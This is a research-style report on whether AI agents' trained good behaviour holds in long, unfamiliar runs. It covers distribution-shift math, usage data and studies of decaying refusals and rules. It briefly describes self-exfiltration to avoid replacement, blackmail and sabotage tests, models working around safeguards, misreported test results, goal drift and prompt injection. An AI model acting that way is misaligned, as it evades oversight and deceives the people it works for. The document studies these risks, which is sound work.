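# AI agents in situations their training rarely covered

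## How agents are trained, and what it means for a situation to be rare in training

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, with some freedom to choose its next step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for another, an agent runs a command or opens a web page, uses the result to choose its next action, and continues until the job is done or something stops it. Agents now work this way for hours and sometimes weeks, keep notes for later sessions, exchange messages with other agents and act on real accounts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of an agentic system that people check on it far less often than it acts.

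Developers train AI agents to be useful and to behave well, which includes doing only what the user authorised and reporting honestly on the work. Critics argue that the training in good behaviour takes place mostly in short, tidy situations, and that good conduct learned in a chat may not carry over to a week of unattended work. Whether they are right depends on how training works and on what "rare in training" means.

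### How training shapes conduct

A language model is first trained to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any document, whether a physics lecture or a story about a computer that turns on its crew. Post-training then narrows this range to the conduct and skills the developer wants. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it aims for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

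*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes one such pipeline. The engineers first made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming. Each specialist learned from examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A program can score a task with a checkable answer. For other tasks, a model graded the attempts against a written rubric. The engineers then merged more than ten specialists into one model by having it write its own answers and training its probabilities for each next word to be closer to those of the specialists.

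In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a training environment, which is a simulated task with tools and a scoring rule. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They describe a clone of the Airbnb website in which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city, and a clone of Excel in which it must build a pivot table. A grader checks the result. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make.

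The update itself rests on simple arithmetic. In the method that Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, treat as representative, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt i receives an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes the steps of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. This rule doesn't directly score behavior in situations that no attempt reached, so what the agent does there depends on what carries over from elsewhere.

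*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes (sealed computing environments where agents practice) in two weeks for 122 coding-agent training jobs. People cannot build environments by hand fast enough to meet this demand, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek has agents build the environments in which other agents train.

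Training environments cover some situations more than others. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said code and mathematics were the most plentiful domains, and another described long end-to-end tasks as a future direction. Chen and colleagues object that automatically generated environments are designed for clear, helpful users and stable tools. Training in good behaviour has sometimes been even narrower. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the environments meant to teach Anthropic's Claude 4 models harmlessness were chats without tool calls. Anthropic has since broadened them.

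### What a context contains

An agent's context, which is everything the model can see when it chooses what to do, changes from one step to the next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, outside data and the message history among its parts. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) explains that tool results and the model's reasoning accumulate until they fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds the model its prompts and runs its tools, may then replace the history with a summary.

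Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, show how little such a context resembles a test question. In their sample question, they tell a model that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. Their mock-up of what an agent would see in the same situation includes colleagues' lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival laboratory and an email that mentions tomorrow's update in passing. The agent would have to infer the dilemma from these details, because nobody states it.

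Scaffolds also change the model's context in ways the user never sees. The DeepSeek-V4 models keep all their earlier reasoning in context during tool use, but in ordinary conversation they drop it whenever a new user message arrives. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that some agent frameworks pass tool results to the model as user messages, which may not trigger the tool-use mode, so the same model may work from a different context on the same task depending on the framework.

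### A ratio of shares

Statisticians have a standard measure for the mismatch between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it later meets. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives it as the ratio of the two densities. For a kind of context c, it becomes

w(c) = p_deploy(c) / p_train(c)

where p_deploy(c) is the share of real use that c makes up and p_train(c) is its share of training. A rare-in-training context is a kind of context with a high w(c). If long unattended runs made up 10% of use and 0.1% of training, their ratio would be 100. No natural cut-off separates high from low.

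The ratio matters because of what it does to averages. Write f(c) for the rate at which the agent fails in contexts of kind c. Its overall failure rate in use is then

F = Σ p_deploy(c) f(c) = Σ p_train(c) w(c) f(c)

The second sum is the failure rate over the training mix, with each kind of context weighted by w(c). A developer who tests a model on the training mix leaves out these weights, and so undercounts the contexts that are more common in use than in training.

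Whether a situation counts as rare in training depends on how finely we sort contexts and which training we count. No two long contexts match word for word, so the finest sorting makes everything new, while a label as broad as "coding" makes nearly everything familiar. The useful categories are based on features that might plausibly affect conduct, such as the length of a run or whether the money is real. The choice of training matters because tool use, for example, can be common in the training that builds skill and almost absent from the training that teaches restraint, as in Claude 4's case. For questions about conduct, how often a situation appears in the training for restraint is usually more informative, though training for skill also affects conduct.

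A small share of training can still include many examples. A kind of task that made up one in ten thousand of Amazon's sandboxes would have come up about 310 times in those two weeks.

### Unseen, seldom seen, newly combined

A high ratio can arise in three ways, which call for different remedies. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets in which conditions differ between training and testing, treats training and test data as mixtures of the same list of domains in different proportions. This is a useful way to describe two of the three.

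A domain may have a training share of zero, as in one of their datasets, which uses images from some hospitals to train a tumour detector and images from another to test it. The ratio is then infinite, and the second sum above fails because reweighting cannot create missing examples. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly. For agents, the unseen item might be an error message in a format that no training environment produced. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) adds that such surprises cascade, because an odd tool output affects the agent's next action, which affects what it sees after that.

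Training may also include a domain, but only rarely. Adding examples or giving more weight to the existing ones can help, but including a domain in training doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on it. In the satellite-image part of *WILDS*, a model trained to identify land use in several regions, including the Americas and Africa, was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa.

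Finally, a situation can be rare because it combines familiar parts in a new way. If contexts vary in 20 respects, each with two settings, there are more than a million combinations. Training could include every setting thousands of times and still miss most of the combinations. Claude 4 is plausibly an example. It could use tools and had practised refusing harmful requests in chat, but its safety training had seldom combined the two.

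### Difficulty, attack and rare behaviour

A situation can be rare in training without being hard. The clearest demonstration uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses them because a shift's difficulty can be separated from its frequency. A larger shift takes more intermediate steps, but a shift of 13 is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded the shift of 13 significantly better than the rare shift of 2. Performance didn't match frequency exactly, since GPT-4 did even better on shifts of 1 and 3, which are less common than 13 in the web text that the researchers counted. Those models are long out of date and the experiment measured skill at a puzzle,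 but its design is still useful because it varies rarity without making the task harder.

The rare contexts discussed here arise without anyone intending them, whereas in a deliberate attack someone chooses the context. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, counting on the model not to reliably distinguish them from its real instructions. Because attackers look for the context with the highest f(c) and supply it, an average over ordinary use is a poor measure of the danger.

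Rare behaviour in familiar contexts is a separate problem. An agent may do something bad once in ten thousand ordinary coding sessions, where w(c) is close to 1. Reinforcement learning has trouble catching this too, because in groups of 64 attempts, the size Chen and colleagues used, such a lapse would appear in about one group in 157. In practice, it is hard to tell rare behaviour in familiar contexts from behaviour caused by rare contexts. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use of its Mythos 5.1 model caught rare cases of the model working around safeguards. To tell whether the behaviour or the circumstances were rare, one would need to know how often the same circumstances passed without incident.

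### An invented example of a changing mix

As a made-up example, suppose an agent fails in 0.01% of runs in familiar contexts and 1% of runs in unfamiliar ones. The model stays the same, but unfamiliar contexts grow from 0.1% of its use to 20%.

| Per million runs | Failures in familiar contexts | Failures in unfamiliar contexts | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar share 0.1% | about 100 | 10 | about 0.011% |
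| Unfamiliar share 20% | 80 | 2,000 | 0.208% |

Overall failure rises roughly 19-fold, and the share of failures that come from unfamiliar contexts rises from about 9% to 96%. At that point, halving the failure rate in familiar contexts would prevent 40 failures per million runs, while halving it in unfamiliar contexts would prevent 1,000.

The total failure rate rose so much mainly because the agent failed a hundred times as often in unfamiliar runs as in familiar ones. If it had failed in 0.02% of unfamiliar runs instead of 1%, the same change of mix would have raised the total only from about 0.010% to 0.012%.

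### The argument in four premises

Critics argue that alignment training mostly compares short text answers, that agents do something else, and that the step from one to the other needs a justification nobody has supplied. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young come close to stating this case. The full case has four premises.

1. The use of agents is moving into contexts that are rare in training.
2. Training covers those contexts thinly, and will go on doing so.
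3. Trained good behaviour holds less well in them.
4. Some of what appears there is coherent goal pursuit, and not mere error.

Testing the premise about use requires records over time, sorted by kind of context. Growth in the number of agents is not enough, because the ratio rises only if the contexts' shares change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) show what a serious measurement involves. They trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts, examined 192 real shifts across time, user groups and regions, and found that models followed instructions less well as prompts differed more from those in training. They studied skill on ordinary prompts, but a study of agents' conduct would need the same methods.

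Evidence on coverage would have to come largely from developers, because only they know their training mix, and the disclosure about Claude 4 concerns a model from 2025. The forecast that coverage will stay thin is based on argument. Kutasov and colleagues concede that they cannot list and train on every scenario, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that outsiders build most of the scaffolds models run in. However, agents that build environments make it easier to vary training, and some companies turn records of real use into training tasks. If situations' shares of training grow as quickly as their shares of use, the ratio between the two will not change and the premise will be false.

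The ideal test of whether good behaviour weakens in situations that training rarely covered would vary only the rarity and keep the temptation and difficulty fixed. The existing results are mixed. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the company's own tests for blackmail and sabotage, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes another failure, in which models carried a behaviour that was right in one context into another where it was wrong. General alignment data did not fix this, but data from the affected domain did.

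However, Kutasov and colleagues improved results on their tests as much by training on 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of chat in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice as by training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. This suggests that good conduct sometimes extends to situations very different from those in training, and that broader training may extend it further. Koh and colleagues also list several real shifts in data, such as restaurant reviews from new users, that caused no appreciable drop in performance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary.

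The last premise concerns the character of the failures, in particular coherent goal pursuit, which is behaviour that keeps steering toward the same outcome across obstacles, reruns and changes of setting. One proposed source is goal misgeneralisation, listed by Syed and colleagues, in which an agent pursues a stand-in goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in use. Their example is an agent that sends spam to maximise replies to its emails. A single alarming transcript cannot establish coherent goal pursuit. Researchers would have to rerun the situation many times, block the agent's route, change the surroundings, and check whether it still pursues the same outcome.

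The first three premises can all be true while the fourth is false. An agent deep in an unfamiliar run might delete the wrong folder and later misreport a test result for unrelated reasons. The 19-fold rise in the invented example would still occur, because f(c) counts failures regardless of cause. But backups and spending limits can limit much of the damage from scattered mistakes, whereas an agent consistently pursuing a goal would try to get around them.

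## How much AI use has moved to autonomous agents

The critics' first premise is that people increasingly use agents in contexts that are rare in training. The first step in testing this is to measure how much work people now give to agents and how closely they supervise it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed records. Both companies sell the agents they measured, and both used AI models to classify the activity so that researchers would not read users' messages.

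### How long agents work between messages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with its API, which other companies use to build on its models. The researchers timed each Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

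That rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work.

The median turn length can stay the same while long turns become longer or more common, for two reasons. First, the median is the length of the middle turn, so stretching the longest turn in a thousand from 25 minutes to 25 hours would not change it. Second, new users arrive, and they tend to give short tasks and watch closely. Suppose 1,000 experienced users take 100 turns a week each, and 0.2% of those turns last over an hour. That makes 200 long turns among 100,000. A few months later the same people run long turns four times as often, but 3,000 newcomers have joined who take 100 turns a week each and never run a long one. There are now 800 long turns among 400,000, so the share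 is still 0.2% even though the number of long turns has quadrupled.

Anthropic says nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed flat because of an influx of new users. It suspects that the influx also shortened the longest turns after mid-January, when the user base doubled within weeks. Another reason it suggests is that users returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. New users may explain the decline, but the longest turns would also have shortened if people had become more cautious.

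People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Some of that difference could be because people who reach 750 sessions were more trusting from the start.

Outside data from spring 2026 show the same pattern of mostly short turns and a few much longer ones. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells analytics to engineering teams, puts the median Claude Code turn at one minute, the 99th percentile at 27 minutes and the 99.9th at 94 minutes. We can't read this as a further doubling since January, because Jellyfish studied different customers and counted idle time. One agent was recorded as running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output.

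### How much work goes to agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, with use of ChatGPT. Codex's weekly active users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. How far AI use had shifted to agents by June depends heavily on whether one counts people or the text that the models wrote.

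| | OpenAI staff | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active users who used Codex | almost all | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |

The first two rows differ so much because a minority of users delegates very large amounts of work. The average engineer at an outside organisation produced 26.8% of their output tokens on Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of these engineers' combined output tokens. The distinction between the two products is also rough, since 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used a tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns.

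Users also gave agents larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests estimated at an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

These are shares of users, and each user who made at least one large request in a month is counted. If every user sent 100 requests a month and large requests were randomly distributed among them, 25.6% of users would correspond to about 3 requests in 1,000, and the December figure to about 2 in 10,000. So day-long tasks could still be a very small share of all requests after growing 14-fold. The sample was also small, at 0.1% of the individual accounts that let OpenAI train on their data.

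The heaviest use is inside OpenAI. On June 11, 2026, the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. That figure had risen by nearly 88% since early April. Nearly 28.6% of staff who used Codex had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. Outside the company, the typical user still ran Codex only occasionally, although daily running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% in organisations and 50% among individuals.

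Legal, recruiting and similar departments at OpenAI went from about 20% of their output tokens on Codex to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide push to adopt it. These figures are more useful as evidence of how quickly a workplace can move to agents than as a guide to what an insurance office does today, because OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, plenty of training and colleagues who build the product.

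### Why token counts exaggerate

The most dramatic figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, and were published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that agents on OpenRouter used nearly five times as many tokens as people did, and that agents' use had grown about 14-fold between February and August 2026.

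More than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached text, which the model had already processed and was reading again. Mboizi (2026), in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*, notes that OpenAI charged a tenth of the normal input price for such text on GPT-5.6 Sol. Re-reading is built into how agents work. If an agent starts with C tokens of instructions and each step adds d tokens to its history, then over n steps it reads

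nC + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total, of which only C + d(n − 1) are new. With 10,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 added per step, a run of 50 steps reads 1.7 million tokens, 59,000 of them new. A run of 100 steps reads almost 6 million. Twice the work has more than tripled the count.

Without the cached text, agents on OpenRouter processed at most about 0.75 tokens for every token of human use, and human use also includes some re-reading. The fivefold lead is therefore weak evidence about how much work agents do. It is slightly better evidence about the contexts they work in, because agents with long histories re-read a lot of text. However, agents doing short jobs can also re-read a lot if each job starts by loading the same long set of instructions.

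### Is typical use still short, supervised and reversible?

People still appear to be involved in most AI use, including most agent use. Anthropic classified 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) made through its API, and found that 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, where people can test and review the results fairly easily. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, describes a typical session as about four exchanges, with about ten actions after each prompt. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users,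 which suggests that many of them are still watching. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, most people who use AI are still chatting with it.

This describes the typical case correctly, but 73% overstates the amount of supervision. Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound because its classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex.

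A person can be involved in an agent's work without paying attention to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and secretly swapped one of its requests for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. Even so, a click on "approve" is much weaker supervision than it appears to be in a usage log.

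Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action instead of asking the user to approve it. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Working without step-by-step approval had been a habit of experienced users, and within months it became the default for new ones. Automated review is still oversight, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. But the February figures on human approval describe the product as it was before this change.

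Even when a small share of actions is irreversible, a much larger share of runs can include at least one. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 8% of ten-action runs and 55% of 100-action runs would include one. The 55% figure is too high for most long runs, because irreversible actions cluster in the runs of agents that do work such as writing to customers all day, while an agent that edits code may never take one.

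The published running times, which make typical use look short, also leave out much of the least supervised use, including most scheduled jobs and unattended loops. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code sessions cover only interactive use, and in its analysis of about 400,000 sessions the company says that the non-interactive use it excluded is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also excluded automated batch jobs from their running times.

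Whether the sceptic is right depends largely on whether one counts people or output. Few consumers had moved to agents by mid-2026, but agents already produced well over half of AI output in the organisations that Johnston and colleagues studied. Output seems the better guide to the risk of accidents, because an agent that takes a thousand actions has far more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question.

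### How much further it could go

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the most difficult work agents can do. Its time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives the latest estimate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

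Forecasts have been too low so far. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March she thought this was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The exact horizons are uncertain, however. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler 2026) reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

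METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a week-long horizon describes how difficult a task agents can complete, not how long they run. It adds that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Jellyfish Research seems to confuse difficulty with running time when it uses METR's trend to predict that agents will run for four hours on one task by the end of 2026. It also expects agents to run around the clock in 2026 and 2027. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring agents, so it would benefit if they did.

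Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do. He compared extrapolations of METR's measure with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those based on the companies' records. This is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon do months of work reliably, but a weaker reason to doubt that people will ask them to. An agent given a task too long for it still spends hours in whatever situation results, and the failed attempt still counts as use.

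Anthropic thinks its models could handle more independence than users give them. If so, runs could get much longer even if the models don't improve. Anthropic earns more when customers delegate more, but the smooth rise in the length of its models' longest turns fits this view.

### What usage data cannot show about training

These studies measured only the numerator of the ratio from the previous section, the share of real use that a kind of context makes up. None of them measured the denominator, its share of training. A context that is new to users can already be common in training. For example, developers know that customers want agents for long coding tasks, so they have a strong commercial reason to build training environments for those tasks well before customers start using agents for them.

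The studies also sort use by convenient measures, such as minutes and estimated human hours, which may have little to do with how an agent behaves. An hour spent waiting for a build may be familiar to the agent, while a two-minute turn could include a request unlike any it has met. Anthropic's count of what Claude Code sessions were for is the closest thing to a record of changing circumstances. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. These changes are toward ordinary office work, which training may well cover.

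Companies can also train on data from new use. The users in OpenAI's sample of day-long tasks had all agreed to let the company train on their data, so the ratio may have stayed flat throughout the rise from 2.1% to 25.6%.

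## What long runs do to trained restraint

According to the usage records, the longest agent runs are getting longer. This is relevant to the critics' third premise, that good behaviour weakens in contexts training rarely covered, only if agents behave differently late in a run than at the start.

An agent may hold back from a harmful act because of its training, as when it refuses to help with fraud, or because of an instruction, as when a user asks it not to delete anything without permission. Training gives a model a general habit of following instructions, but the user's particular instruction exists only in the context. Over a long run, the habit could weaken or the instruction could drop out of the context.

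### Why length could matter

As a run goes on, the instructions stay in the context word for word but make up a smaller part of it. A 500-token set of rules is 10% of a 5,000-token context and 0.1% of a 500,000-token one. Models don't give every token equal weight, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less influence, and experiments are needed to measure how much this matters.

During a long run, the model's own earlier outputs become examples for what it does next. Pretraining taught the model to continue documents in keeping with what came before, and an agent's history is a document full of its own actions. If the agent has skipped a check twenty times, its context contains twenty examples of skipping the check. The same tendency can help when the earlier work was careful.

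The history may eventually outgrow the context window. The scaffold then usually has a model replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent cannot recover it unless it is also stored elsewhere, such as in a file.

### How mistakes compound

In the classic analysis of long runs, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions, for instance to drive a car in a video game. The recordings contain only the situations that a good driver gets into. Once the program strays towards the edge of the track, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

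Let ε be the chance that the learner errs at any one step in the situations the expert encountered, and let T be the number of steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost of the run. A simple worst case shows where the square comes from. Suppose the first mistake ruins every later step. The chance that a mistake has happened by step t is about εt while that number is small, and adding this up over all T steps gives about εT²/2 ruined steps. If the learner recovered at once from every mistake, there would be only εT. With one error per thousand steps, the expected numbers are:

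| Steps in the run | Bad steps if the learner recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems total error does grow with the square of the run's length. But εT² is an upper bound, and many tasks allow some recovery. For example, a coding agent that introduces a bug can often see the failed test and fix the line.

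Their remedy is to train the learner on its own runs. The learner acts, an expert labels the right action in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those labels along with all the earlier ones. After several rounds, the training data includes the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost is then at most uεT. Here ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If a wrong action spoils everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

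Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, so today's agents get some of this practice, but only at the run lengths that training included. Ross and colleagues collect runs of T steps, and their guarantee is for runs of that length. An agent that practised on runs of 200 steps has no such guarantee at step 5,000, unless the situations there look much like the earlier ones. A score also provides less guidance than an expert who corrects every step. If the score depends only on whether the finished code works, more practice will not correct an agent that breaks the user's rules along the way.

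### Refusals in a padded context

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested how context length affects trained refusals. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools and either a harmful task, such as spreading disinformation, or a harmless counterpart. To isolate the effect of length, they chose versions of the tasks with step-by-step instructions, which all their models could complete in a short context. They then added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the request. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks.

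Two of the four models, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, accept a million tokens or more, yet the researchers report that the performance of models with such large context windows had dropped by more than 50% at 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks. Padding after the request reduced performance more than padding before it.

Refusal rates moved in opposite directions in different models. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% when 200,000 random tokens were added after the request. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high with up to 150,000 tokens of padding.

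An agent does harm only if it attempts a harmful task and succeeds. If it refuses a share r of harmful tasks and succeeds at a share s of those it attempts, then it completes

h = (1 − r)s

of them. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its s was probably close to zero as well. It refused less, but it could no longer do much of anything. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. A model that declines because it has lost track of the task is less dangerous for the moment, but it hasn't become more careful.

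A model that refuses less in long contexts and still works well would be more worrying, and DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this. Its score on harmful tasks rose as padding grew to 50,000 tokens, perhaps because it refused slightly less often. Its score on harmless tasks fell by only 10 points over the whole range. The effect was small, and refusals jumped again near the model's maximum length. Any loss of refusals will matter more as developers make models more competent in long contexts, but GPT-5's steady refusals suggest that such a loss isn't inevitable.

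These results are weak evidence of how current models behave in real runs. Two of the four models were small or built for speed, and all four date from 2025. The padding was random words and crime novels, which differ from the logs, code and tool results that fill an agent's context. Most importantly, the padding included no record of the agent's own actions.

### One prohibition that faded

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, lengthened the context with a conversation instead of padding. Over 4,416 trials, 12 models debugged a simulated web application. At turn 2 they read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. At some point between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a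 detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules.

In Gamage's headline result, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements held at 100%. Those figures come from one model, Mistral Large 3, and the prohibition was a ban on bullet points. By turn 25 the model obeyed that ban in 20% of reports. Its compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but at turn 25 it still obeyed each of the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of reports.

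Other models behaved differently. Gemma 4 31B kept nearly every rule at every depth, while GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5. Models could also fail to meet requirements. Qwen 3.5 left a required closing tag out of most of its reports, regardless of depth. The study therefore shows that a prohibition can fade during an ordinary conversation, but not that prohibitions generally do.

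A strength of the design is that the request for a report was the same at every depth, so the temptation to use bullet points stayed roughly fixed while the conversation before it grew. This is close to the ideal test of the third premise, except that the rules were arbitrary and breaking them hurt nobody. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether compliance with a rule such as "never reveal API keys" would fade at the same rate.

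Gamage thinks the main cause is that the policy file gets less of the model's attention as the context grows. But the model's own earlier replies could explain part of the result. Every reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example of how to follow that rule. A reply that follows the rule against bullet points has no visible sign of doing so, while a reply that breaks it gives the model bullet points to copy. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

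Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, broke more rules when Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. Neutral filler of similar length produced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so length alone did not explain the failures.

### Drifting away from a goal

An older set of experiments gives stronger evidence about the model's own examples. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that each managed a simulated stock portfolio. The agent's lasting goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for up to 64 trading quarters and then switch back. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku strayed further from the original goal the longer they had pursued profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases after the switch always followed the original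 goal, but in the hardest setting it kept many polluting stocks it should have sold. All the models were worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones.

The researchers then changed the history to find out what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping the length the same, the agent drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless strings, it did worse as the number of strings in its context grew. When they emptied the context but left the portfolio intact, longer profit phases no longer produced more drift. The agent's past behaviour therefore seems to matter more than its distance from the original instruction. Arike and colleagues call some of this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, experiments that only pad the context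 leave out much of what makes a long run difficult.

Newer models do much better than those four on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models the goal of maximising profit, then exposed them to news and messages that favoured protecting the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted from this goal over 30 steps, while newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly drifted.

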